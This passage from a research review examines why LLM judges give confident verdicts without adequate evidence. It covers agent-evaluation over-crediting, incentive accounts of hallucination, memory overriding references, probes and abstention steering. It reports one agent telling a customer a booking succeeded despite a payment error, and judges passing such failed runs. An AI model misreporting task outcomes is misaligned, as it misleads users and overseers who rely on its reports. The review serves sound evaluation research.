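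Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) do report rates in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. Their judge read each agent's actions, the tool results and the final answer, but not the final state of the database. They tested it on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must buy a product that fits a description. The table compares their results with Im's. The numbers of successful runs that Im's judge passed are calculated from the published counts.

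| Judge | Benchmark | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, from Im | tau2-bench | 929 of 1,007 (92%) | 1,136 of 1,153 (99%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general rubric | tau-bench | 9 of 52 (17%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, same rubric with four graded examples | tau-bench | 17 of 52 (33%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general rubric | WebShop | 23 of 47 (49%) | not reported |

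The judge in the second row passed only 20% of the successful runs, so its verdict was almost no guide to whether the agent had succeeded, even though its 17% looks much better than Im's 92%. GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts were hardly more informative, because it passed nearly everything.

The rates also depend heavily on the task. On tau-bench, the Qwen judge with the general rubric passed 7 of the 16 failed airline runs but only 2 of the 36 failed shop runs. Quinn and colleagues used the same small model as both agent and judge, so their figures may not apply to stronger judges, or to stronger agents whose failures are less obvious. A rubric they developed lowered the number of failed runs that the judge passed from 9 to 6 on tau-bench and from 23 to 22 on WebShop.

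The hidden database doesn't explain all these passes. In one airline run, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge with the general rubric gave the run a pass and a high score, although the error message was in its packet. Neither study ran the same judge with access to the database, so we can't tell how many of the wrong passes that access would have prevented.

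Hidden state can also lead a judge to mark a successful run as failed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists "invisible state change" among the reasons for such errors. A phone agent may have changed a setting or deleted an item without changing what the screen shows. The missing evidence would then have supported a pass, whereas in Flynt's example it would have supported a fail.

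## Theories of why guessing wins over admitting a gap

Some of the judges described so far could have answered "not enough information" or "cannot_decide" but took a side anyway. The best-known explanation for such behaviour comes from research on chatbot hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess because developers compare and tune them with tests that reward guessing. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

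### Why a guess never loses on a benchmark

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

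Under this rule, a guess can't score lower than an abstention. If p is the probability that a model's best answer is right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better on average even at p = 0.01. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

This matters only if developers build models to do well on such tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), an updated version of the paper, that scores guide the choice of training data, architectures and algorithms. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstained more than o4-mini and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower because o4-mini answered almost every question, even though it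 got more than three quarters wrong.

They also tried a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Reinforcement learning can apply the same rule more directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that developers use both as a benchmark and for training. One common training method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts gets the right number by luck, six give wrong numbers and one says "I don't know". If the right number scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average reward is 1/8. Training then reinforces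 the lucky guess, which is 7/8 above the average, and discourages "I don't know" as much as each wrong number, because they are all 1/8 below it.

The conclusion is that guessing persists because it is rewarded. This is a fairly modest claim about pressure on developers and models. In its summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but holds that they encourage guessing.

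### What a penalty changes

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Whoever sets the test chooses a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 version uses 3.) Answering at p = 0.4 now has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so abstaining is better.

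Xu traces the idea of a threshold to Chow, who worked out in 1957 that a character-recognition system should decline to name a character whenever no candidate's probability reaches a set threshold. The penalty above puts that threshold at t. If a judge is certain that a claim must be either true or false, one of the two verdicts always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a penalty of 1 point (t = 0.5) would never make abstaining the better choice.

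A threshold also helps only if the model estimates p well. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale and warns that the incentive does not ensure good estimates. Models are often well calibrated after pretraining, when they learn to predict text, but Kalai and colleagues note that later training can make them less calibrated. The panel that ruled the face-mask claim "refuted" had a mean confidence of 0.96, so no threshold below that would have made it abstain.

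### From exam questions to judging

Nobody seems to have tested the incentive account on judges directly. Xu notes that it predicts the pattern in *Cherry-pick Override*, where judges underused both "not enough information" and "conflicting", but did not test the account because outsiders can't observe how the judges were trained.

The account applies to judges only if a habit of guessing on exam questions carries over to grading. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that such habits spread, and links the GSM8K reward to Yin's finding that training on those problems led to hallucinated tools. But the habit can't be very strong in every judge. The two Qwen judges abstained on most of the packets without evidence, and Claude Opus 5 abstained on all 26 blank error steps. They wouldn't have done so if their training had taught them only that abstaining is never rewarded.

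In some experiments, researchers state a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and check whether the model responds to it. These experiments all tested models that answer questions, not judges. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a number of points that the researchers varied. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reviews this work, the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty.

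Other studies in that review found that models responded to penalties for wrong answers, but not in the way that would maximize their expected score. Frontier models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, and made better choices about when to answer if the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. They could evidently do some of the reasoning but didn't apply it unprompted. In another study, GPT-4o was told to answer any question it was more than 10% sure of, but it abstained on 47% of questions, which looks more like excessive caution than a habit of guessing.

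None of this refutes the incentive account, which concerns rewards during training. A model that learned to guess in training may well ignore a penalty that appears only in its prompt. One study in the review fits this reading. Models trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than a confidence cutoff applied afterwards, but one model that had to adapt to different penalties responded to them only weakly.

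To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with right-or-wrong rewards and the other with a penalty for wrong answers, then run both as judges on packets with the evidence removed. If the incentive account is right, the copy trained with the penalty should give fewer unsupported verdicts. If both copies gave them equally often, that would be evidence against the account.

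### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* comes closer to such a test, though it too uses models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A typical question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without stating the dog's weight. For some of the maths and science questions, they deleted everything before the final question, much as a faulty pipeline might cut a packet short.

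Model size made almost no difference to abstention, but the type of training did. The Tülu 3 models, which are built on Llama 3.1, include a version from each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention on unanswerable questions, as the incentive account predicts.

For questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few questions of this kind. If so, part of the problem was a lack of examples of the right behaviour, rather than training that rewarded guessing. This matters for judges because questions with missing context most closely resemble an incomplete packet.

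The paper also compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. With more room to reason, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and sometimes less often. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

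This evidence about rewards is limited because both models learned from reasoning written by other models, so any effect of rewards reached them indirectly. The results also come from models available by mid-2025. Varying the reasoning effort of a third model, OpenAI's o1, had mixed effects.

Later results on judges show a different pattern. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), reasoning at length usually made judges lower their scores more when the image was black. That study measured scores rather than abstentions, so both findings can be right, but reasoning doesn't seem to always make judges worse at handling missing evidence.

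### What the judge already believes

A judge without evidence can still favor the label that is most often correct. In AVeriTeC's development set, 305 of the 500 claims are labeled "refuted", presumably because fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims. A judge that always answered "refuted" would be right 61% of the time without reading anything, while one that always answered "not enough evidence" would be right only 7% of the time.

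The judge's task differs from the exam in the incentive argument because "not enough evidence" is one of AVeriTeC's labels and earns a full point when correct. Abstaining still scores worse than guessing because that label is rarely correct. A small penalty for wrong answers wouldn't change this, since always answering "refuted" would still earn an average of 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 points per claim with a penalty of 1 point. With a penalty of 3 points, the average would fall to 0.61 − 1.17 = −0.56.

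A judge isn't given these proportions, but it may have learned in training that claims under investigation are often false. That would fit the Qwen judges' tendency to answer "refuted" when the evidence was missing, although their prompt also made "refuted" easier to justify than "supported".

A judge may also supply the particular fact from memory, correctly or not. Memory is least reliable for details that rarely appear in training data. Kalai and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time. A small library's Saturday hours probably appear rarely too.

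In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges grade from memory even when they are given a reference answer. They did this by altering the reference answers. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person, Joyce John II. The judge then graded one answer that matched the altered reference and one that matched the original. It was supposed to follow the reference it was given, so it should have accepted the first and rejected the second.

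The study covered 13 judges and four datasets. The table shows accuracy on science questions from the SciQ dataset, where most judges had their largest drops.

| Judge | Random replacement: original → altered reference | Plausible replacement: original → altered reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
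| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that ignored the altered reference and graded only from correct memory would score 0%. One that accepted only answers matching both its memory and the reference would reject everything and score 50%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, which is close to the second pattern. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell most on answers that matched the altered reference, which judges often rejected.

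The effect was stronger when the replacement was a famous person and weaker for questions whose answers change quickly, where a judge's beliefs are probably less firm. It almost disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges can follow the reference when it doesn't contradict their beliefs. But for those questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's belief, and judges followed it about as well as they followed the replacement. Perhaps they held their mistaken beliefs less firmly than their correct ones.

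The paper describes the drop as substantial for all judges, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B also followed the reference much better than the ordinary version. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped less. Its drop on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements, but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones.

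A judge may have good reason to reject an absurd reference, since real reference answers sometimes contain mistakes. The experiment also tests cases where the packet conflicts with the judge's memory, not cases where the packet lacks evidence. It shows that memory can override evidence that is present. Memory may have even more influence when the evidence is missing, because nothing in the packet contradicts the remembered answer.

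If memory drives unsupported verdicts, judges should give them more often about well-known facts than about obscure ones, and those verdicts should be right more often than chance. Equal rates of unsupported verdicts on real claims and on invented claims about fictional people would count against this explanation. Some unsupported verdicts clearly don't depend on remembered facts. The judges that flagged blank steps in agent runs could hardly have known the specific actions from training, though they may have relied on a general expectation, such as that agents often make mistakes.

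### What the task asks for

A task's setup can also produce unsupported verdicts. A judge given a true-or-false field has to take a side or break the format. Even when a judge is free to abstain, the instructions may imply that the evidence is there. In *Mirage*, an instruction to rely on the visual evidence made most models describe nonexistent pictures nearly every time.

If the setup is to blame, changing the prompt should change the rate of guessing even when the packet stays the same. Models that answer questions provide good evidence for this. The speech models answered fewer unanswerable questions when they were allowed to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews one study in which adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions greatly increased abstention, and another in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

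More abstention isn't necessarily better. An explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B stop answering most questions, presumably including some it could have answered correctly. This finding is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the incentive account, in which the model weighs its chance of being right against the penalty for an error. If that account were right, the size of the penalty would affect abstention more than the wording of the instruction.

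If judges still gave unsupported verdicts with neutral wording and a clear option to abstain, that would count against the forced-choice explanation. The existing evidence comes close to showing this. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged most of the blank steps although it could have answered "cannot_decide", and the 9B Qwen judge took a side on some stripped packets despite an instruction to abstain in its prompt. In *AbstentionBench*, models could reply in free text and still gave definite answers to questions that had none. Forced choice therefore explains only some unsupported verdicts.

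### Rivals or parts of one explanation

The effects described by these explanations can mostly combine. Under Chow's rule, a judge that can abstain gives a verdict when its confidence in the best one exceeds some threshold. Memory and base rates can raise that confidence. Training that never rewards abstention can lower the judge's effective threshold, and so can instructions that presume a verdict. If the format doesn't allow abstention, the threshold no longer matters. Nobody has shown that judges make this comparison internally, but the rule helps keep track of what each explanation would change.

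The causes are hard to separate because addressing either one can make a judge abstain. Suppose a judge is 61% confident that a claim is false, based only on the base rate, and its threshold for answering is 50%. It will answer "refuted". It would abstain if training raised the threshold to 75%, or if an instruction stopped it from using the base rate and its confidence fell to 40%. If one of these remedies works, the other cause may still have been present.

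The explanations predict that different changes will affect the rate of confident verdicts. An experiment could give one judge both famous and invented claims, without evidence, under prompts with and without an option to abstain. A large difference between famous and invented claims would suggest that memory matters, and a large difference between the prompts would suggest that the format does. If the judge still gave verdicts on invented claims when it had a clear option to abstain, training and base rates would remain as possible explanations. Retraining the judge with a penalty, or changing how often the claims in its examples are false, could help distinguish between them.

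These theories assume that the judge treats the evidence as missing. A judge that treats a black image as the real picture, or a line reading "in force" as an established fact, may be confident because the packet appears to settle the question. A penalty for guessing would do little to correct that mistake, because the judge would not treat its verdict as a guess.

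## Tests of whether judges notice the gap

A judge that gives an unsupported verdict may have missed the gap in the evidence, or it may have noticed the gap and given a verdict anyway. The fix depends on which happened, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell. A judge that misses gaps needs help finding them, but one that notices them needs a reason to abstain, which its training may not have supplied if the incentive argument is right.

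### Asking the judge a second question

Xu studied this with conflicting rather than missing evidence. In the face-mask example, a judge that answers "refuted" may have missed the passage about patients with lung disease, or noticed it and ruled against the claim anyway.

Xu gave four judges the AVeriTeC claims and evidence a second time, in new sessions without their earlier verdicts. Xu asked only whether the evidence included both material support for the claim and material evidence against it, and required an exact quotation for each side. The new prompt contained no mention of fact-checking and no list of verdicts. For the face-mask claim, a judge would have had to quote both passages.

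A judge could do well on this test by finding conflict everywhere, so Xu set conditions in advance. First, a judge had to report two sides on at least 70% of the conflicting claims it had correctly labelled "conflicting". Second, it had to report two sides on fewer than half of the claims where it had taken a side and the reference label agreed. Third, it had to report two sides clearly more often on conflicting claims where it had taken a side than on the claims in the second condition. Two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, failed the first condition with 56% and 54%, so the test can't show whether they notice conflicts.

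The table shows how often the other two judges reported two sides. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Took a side, but label was "conflicting" | Took a side, and label agreed | Label was "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 of 44 (66%) | 6 of 80 (8%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28 of 45 (62%) | 10 of 86 (12%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |

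When asked, both judges could quote evidence for each side on most of the conflicting claims where they had taken one side. GPT-5.6 Terra could do this for 66% of those claims, not far below the 79% it reached on conflicting claims it had labelled correctly. A failure to understand the evidence therefore explains only some of its one-sided verdicts.

However, the second question drew the judges' attention to the conflict. As Xu acknowledges, the answers show that the judges could recognise it when prompted, but not that they had noticed it while reaching their verdicts.

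A judge can also see both sides and have good reason to choose one. Hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen, and the passage about lung patients concerns raised carbon dioxide levels, so "refuted" is a defensible reading. That verdict came from the older panel of three models, not from either judge in the table. It is harder to defend under Xu's prompt, which told judges not to reduce mixed evidence to "refuted". But people also disagree about which claims are mixed. In the trial review of 20 claims, one reviewer considered three truly conflicting and the other considered two, with no claim in common. Some of the 44 and 45 one-sided verdicts may therefore be correct.

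In the older panel, majority voting sometimes hid that one model had detected a problem. Xu examined 27 of the panel's one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims. All three models agreed on 14, but in the other 13, two models outvoted one that had not taken a side. One of those 13 verdicts was on the claim that waving the British flag will result in arrest. The evidence contradicted this as a general rule but described legal and political disputes over flags in Northern Ireland. One model answered "conflicting", and the panel returned "refuted".

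### Why the result does not carry over to missing evidence

The four judges reported two sides in only 6% to 14% of cases where the evidence was insufficient. Xu concludes that the judges can tell absent evidence from conflicting evidence but still take a side in both cases.

The low rates don't show that the judges noticed anything missing. Suppose a judge must check whether the library closes at four on Saturdays, using the library page that stops after Friday. If it notices that Saturday is missing, it will answer "no" when asked whether the evidence points both ways. If it mistakes Friday's closing time for Saturday's, it will also answer "no", because it reads the evidence as pointing one way. "No" is also the correct answer when the evidence does settle the claim, and the table shows similar rates for those claims.

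A better question would be whether the evidence is enough to settle the claim. The quotations could also help, because a judge that answers "refuted" but finds nothing to quote against the claim contradicts its own verdict. Xu has published the raw replies, but the paper reports only how often a judge found both sides.

### Evidence that the judge had already listed

In another experiment, each judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim. In a new session, it then received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. The table covers the conflicting claims on which the judge still took a side.

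| Judge | Own list contained opposing items |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 of 58 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13 of 37 (35%) |

The median number of opposing items was two. In one respect this is stronger evidence than the second question, because the judge had its own summary of the opposing evidence available when it gave the verdict. But a judge may list a weak objection for completeness and then reasonably dismiss it. Xu doesn't report how often the lists contained opposing items when the evidence was really one-sided, so we can't tell in how many of these cases that happened.

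Xu also points out that the lists and the second question gave similar rates for the two judges that passed the test: 67% and 66% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 70% and 62% for Claude Sonnet 5. This somewhat supports the view that both methods measure the same thing, but the two rates cover different sets of claims because listing the evidence changed some verdicts.

The lists could be more revealing when evidence is missing, because a verdict of "refuted" would be hard to justify if the judge had listed nothing on either side. But Xu reports the lists only for claims labelled "conflicting".

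### Why token probabilities revealed nothing

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a judge's choice between "refutes" and "conflicting" was close, both might have a sizeable probability when it writes the verdict. Xu looked for this in gpt-oss-120b.

In the first attempt, the judge had to give its verdict as a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the letter it chose were punctuation marks and other text fragments. The letters for the other verdicts had probabilities below one in ten billion.

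The second attempt used the normal format, in which the judge writes one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict. In 279 replies, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. The judge took a side on 57 claims labelled "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens for any of them.

According to Xu, the reasoning has already determined the verdict by the time the judge states it. If the judge has just written that the evidence disproves the claim, "refutes" is almost certain to follow, however close the decision was. This explanation fits the second attempt better than the first, in which the judge wrote no reasoning, unless it had reasoned before replying. In either case, a near-certain verdict token doesn't show that the judge never considered the alternative.

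### Whether explanations reflect what drove the verdict

A judge's written reasoning may not show whether it noticed the gap, because a judge can write a plausible explanation for a verdict that depended on something else. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing an irrelevant label and leaving the texts unchanged. Their study concerns misleading cues, not missing evidence.

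Five small models each read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and briefly explained the choice. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so neither was likely to be much better. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

Each judge saw the summaries without labels, or with labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older summarising software. The researchers also swapped these labels or replaced them with a "placebo", a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1.

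| Judge | No labels | Labels | Swapped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges never declared a tie here, although the prompt allowed it. Labels changed their verdicts, but probably not because the judges trusted language models more. If they had, swapping the labels should have moved their preference to summary 2, but all five still favoured summary 1. The presence of a label seems to have mattered more than its meaning, though the study doesn't establish why.

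In another test, the judges compared summaries with swapped labels and were then given the original labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. The labels alone can't explain this either, because Mistral 7B preferred summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

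The results on explanations are harder to interpret. In cases where the swapped labels had not changed the verdict, Tapwal and colleagues measured whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the label-favoured choice (scored 1) or of the opposite choice (scored 0). Mistral 7B had the highest average, about 0.43, and three of the judges scored 0.10 or less. Tapwal and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign that explanations follow the labels. But every judge averaged below 0.5, so the explanations were more often closer to the opposite description, and the paper gives no score for explanations written without labels.

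They also measured how much the explanations changed, using

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and runs from −1 to 1. The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 would require similarities of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. These figures may therefore measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed.

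The clearest evidence comes from a prompt that told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Without labels, they declared 710 to 840 ties per 1,000 pairs, so they could evidently treat the summaries as equal. With labels of any kind, they declared only 71 to 240 ties per 1,000.

When the judges had to write notes with quotations before scoring the summaries, they declared between 816 and 937 ties in every condition. This resembles Xu's finding that a suitable question can reveal something the usual verdict does not reflect. But nearly all the pairs were ties, so a judge that declared a tie every time would have done even better. The study also gives no confidence intervals.

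### Looking for the gap inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input or the reply from these numbers. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. That doesn't mean that the model uses the information.

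Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Mirage Probes*, 2026) tested whether a probe can detect when a model answers a question about an image without relying on the image. Unlike in *Mirage*, the image was present, so they could not directly observe whether the model used it. Instead, they ran each question with and without the image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its reply as not relying on the image. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled its reply with the image as relying on it.

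A probe can do well on such labels by picking up differences in topic or style. To limit this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model rephrase each question four times and looked for questions whose label changed with the phrasing. They trained the probes on pairs of replies to these questions, with both replies in a pair about the same image. As a control, they trained a classifier on only the words of the replies.

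In the table, a guess would be right 50% of the time. The "difference probe" received the difference between the activations with and without the image.

| Model and test | Training examples available | Words only | Probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 2B, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 98 | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5 2B, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis2.5 2B, MedXpertQA | 18 | 67% | 68% | 71% |
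| Qwen3-VL 32B, VQA-RAD | 222 | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, MedXpertQA | 202 | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The ordinary probe beat the control by 1 to 13 percentage points, so the activations seem to contain some information beyond the wording of the reply. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because they come from whichever of three ways of averaging the activations worked best. When Ben-Levi and colleagues probed a different part of Ovis2.5 on MedXpertQA, the ordinary probe scored 63% and the control scored 67%, although they state that the ordinary probe always beat the control. There were only 18 examples, so neither result means much.

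The difference probe's high accuracy is less surprising, because the labels come from comparing the runs with and without the image, and this probe has access to both runs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the label covers two different processes: a model may answer from the wording of the question, or it may build an internal representation of an image that it never saw. To estimate how much the wording helps, they compared the probability that Ovis2.5 gave the correct answer a after reading the question Q with its probability after a generic prompt:

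PHI = log p(a | Q) − log p(a | "What is the answer?")

The average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the wording didn't help. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, which may mean that invented images are more common there. If so, a model may fail to detect a gap because its internal representation has filled it. Ben-Levi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since all their evidence is correlational.

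### Changing the activations

A probe only reads activations, but *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that changed them in small question-answering models. The researchers wrote 64 pairs of questions for each cause of abstention. In one pair, the first question was when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. The second left out the year, which made it ambiguous because more than one film has that title. In another pair, the first question was who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the second was who wrote an invented novel.

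For each cause, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the answerable questions from those for the questions that the model should decline. They scaled the result to length 1 and called it an *abstention direction*. They then added a multiple m of it to the model's activations as it answered new questions:

new activations = old activations + m × direction

The main model, Qwen3-4B, abstained more often on both ambiguous questions and questions about invented things with m = 16 in some of the middle layers, and less often with m = −16. Random directions had no such effect, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the result.

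In one example, the model was asked an ambiguous question about a bill on the Pledge of Allegiance and confidently gave the wrong date, 1940. With the direction added, its reasoning noted that there were several such bills, and it asked which one the user meant. The paper interprets this as a change in the model's recognition of uncertainty. But adding the direction also made the model decline more questions it could have answered. The direction may therefore have made the model more inclined to decline in general, and the model may then have produced a reason for declining.

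The evidence is weakest for the ambiguous questions, which resemble an incomplete packet more closely than questions about invented novels do. The researchers divided the distance between the activations for the two halves of the pairs by the variation within each half. This ratio reached 1.15 for invented things but didn't rise notably in the middle layers for ambiguous questions. The model may represent a missing detail less distinctly than an unfamiliar name, but the difference could also arise because the ambiguous pairs differed by less text.

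Neither experiment examined a judge. Researchers could test whether a judge detects a gap while it decides by training a probe to tell complete packets from incomplete ones and applying it before the judge starts writing its reasoning. If the probe worked, they could then change the activations it relied on. If the judge then abstained more often on incomplete packets, without a similar rise on complete ones, that would be evidence that it uses this information.

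## Trials of remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tried to reduce unsupported verdicts by changing the prompt, the answer options or the software around the judge. Any of these changes can also make the judge abstain when the evidence is sufficient, or object to correct work, so a trial needs to measure both the drop in unsupported verdicts and any rise in these other errors. Some trials measured only one of the two, and several used conflicting evidence instead of missing evidence.

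### Letting the judge decline

Lee and colleagues reran their tests with black images and blank questions on three judges, this time letting the judges reply "N/A" instead of giving a score. The table shows how often they replied "N/A".

| Change to the input | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL 8B | LLaVA-Critic 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Blank question | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
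| Both | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Unrelated question | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Harmless changes (average of four) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Averaged over the first three rows, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL declined to score about half of the items, and LLaVA-Critic declined about a tenth. These rates varied widely depending on what was missing. GPT-5 mini declined most items when it had neither the question nor the image, but it gave scores to 91% of the answers when it had the question but only a black image.

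The wording of the new option may explain part of this difference. The prompt allowed "N/A" when the instruction or the response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess, conditions that don't mention the image. A judge might therefore not use "N/A" for a black image, although a blank question clearly qualifies.

The option caused almost no needless abstentions. After changes that left the evidence intact, such as rotating the image, no judge abstained on more than 0.5% of the items in any test.

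The option to decline had a less obvious effect on the answers that the judges still scored. Without the option, GPT-5 mini lowered its scores by 0.337 of the possible fall when the question and the image were both missing. With the option, the figure for the remaining answers was 0.148. A decrease is expected, because Lee and colleagues left declined items out of the calculation, and a judge presumably declines the items it would otherwise have marked down most.

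That explanation doesn't fully account for LLaVA-Critic's result. Its figure for black images fell from 0.238 to 0.146, although it declined only 4.9% of those items. Even if all the declined items had previously dropped to the lowest score, removing them would have left an average of about 0.20. The judge therefore seems to have become more lenient on the items it didn't decline. Perhaps it treated items as acceptable if it could score them at all, but the study doesn't test this.

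Leaving abstentions out of the accuracy calculation can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 cases right, then is allowed to abstain and declines 20 cases, including 10 it would have got right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 75% (60 of 80), although it gives fewer right answers. Readers need to know the share of cases the judge declined to interpret such a figure.

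In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria. They offered "cannot assess" as an answer and left abstentions out of the accuracy figures. For criteria with graded levels, the option read "Cannot assess / not applicable", which combines two situations. A judge might choose it because a criterion about quotations doesn't apply to an answer that needs none, or because it received only half of an essay and can't assess the ending. The number of times a judge chose this option therefore doesn't measure how often it noticed missing evidence. Separate options would make the replies more useful.

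### Telling the judge what to check

Lee and colleagues also tried two prompts that instructed the same three judges to use all of the input. One told the judge to verify the question, the image and the answer. The other told it to break the task into criteria, inspect each part of the input separately and then combine its findings.

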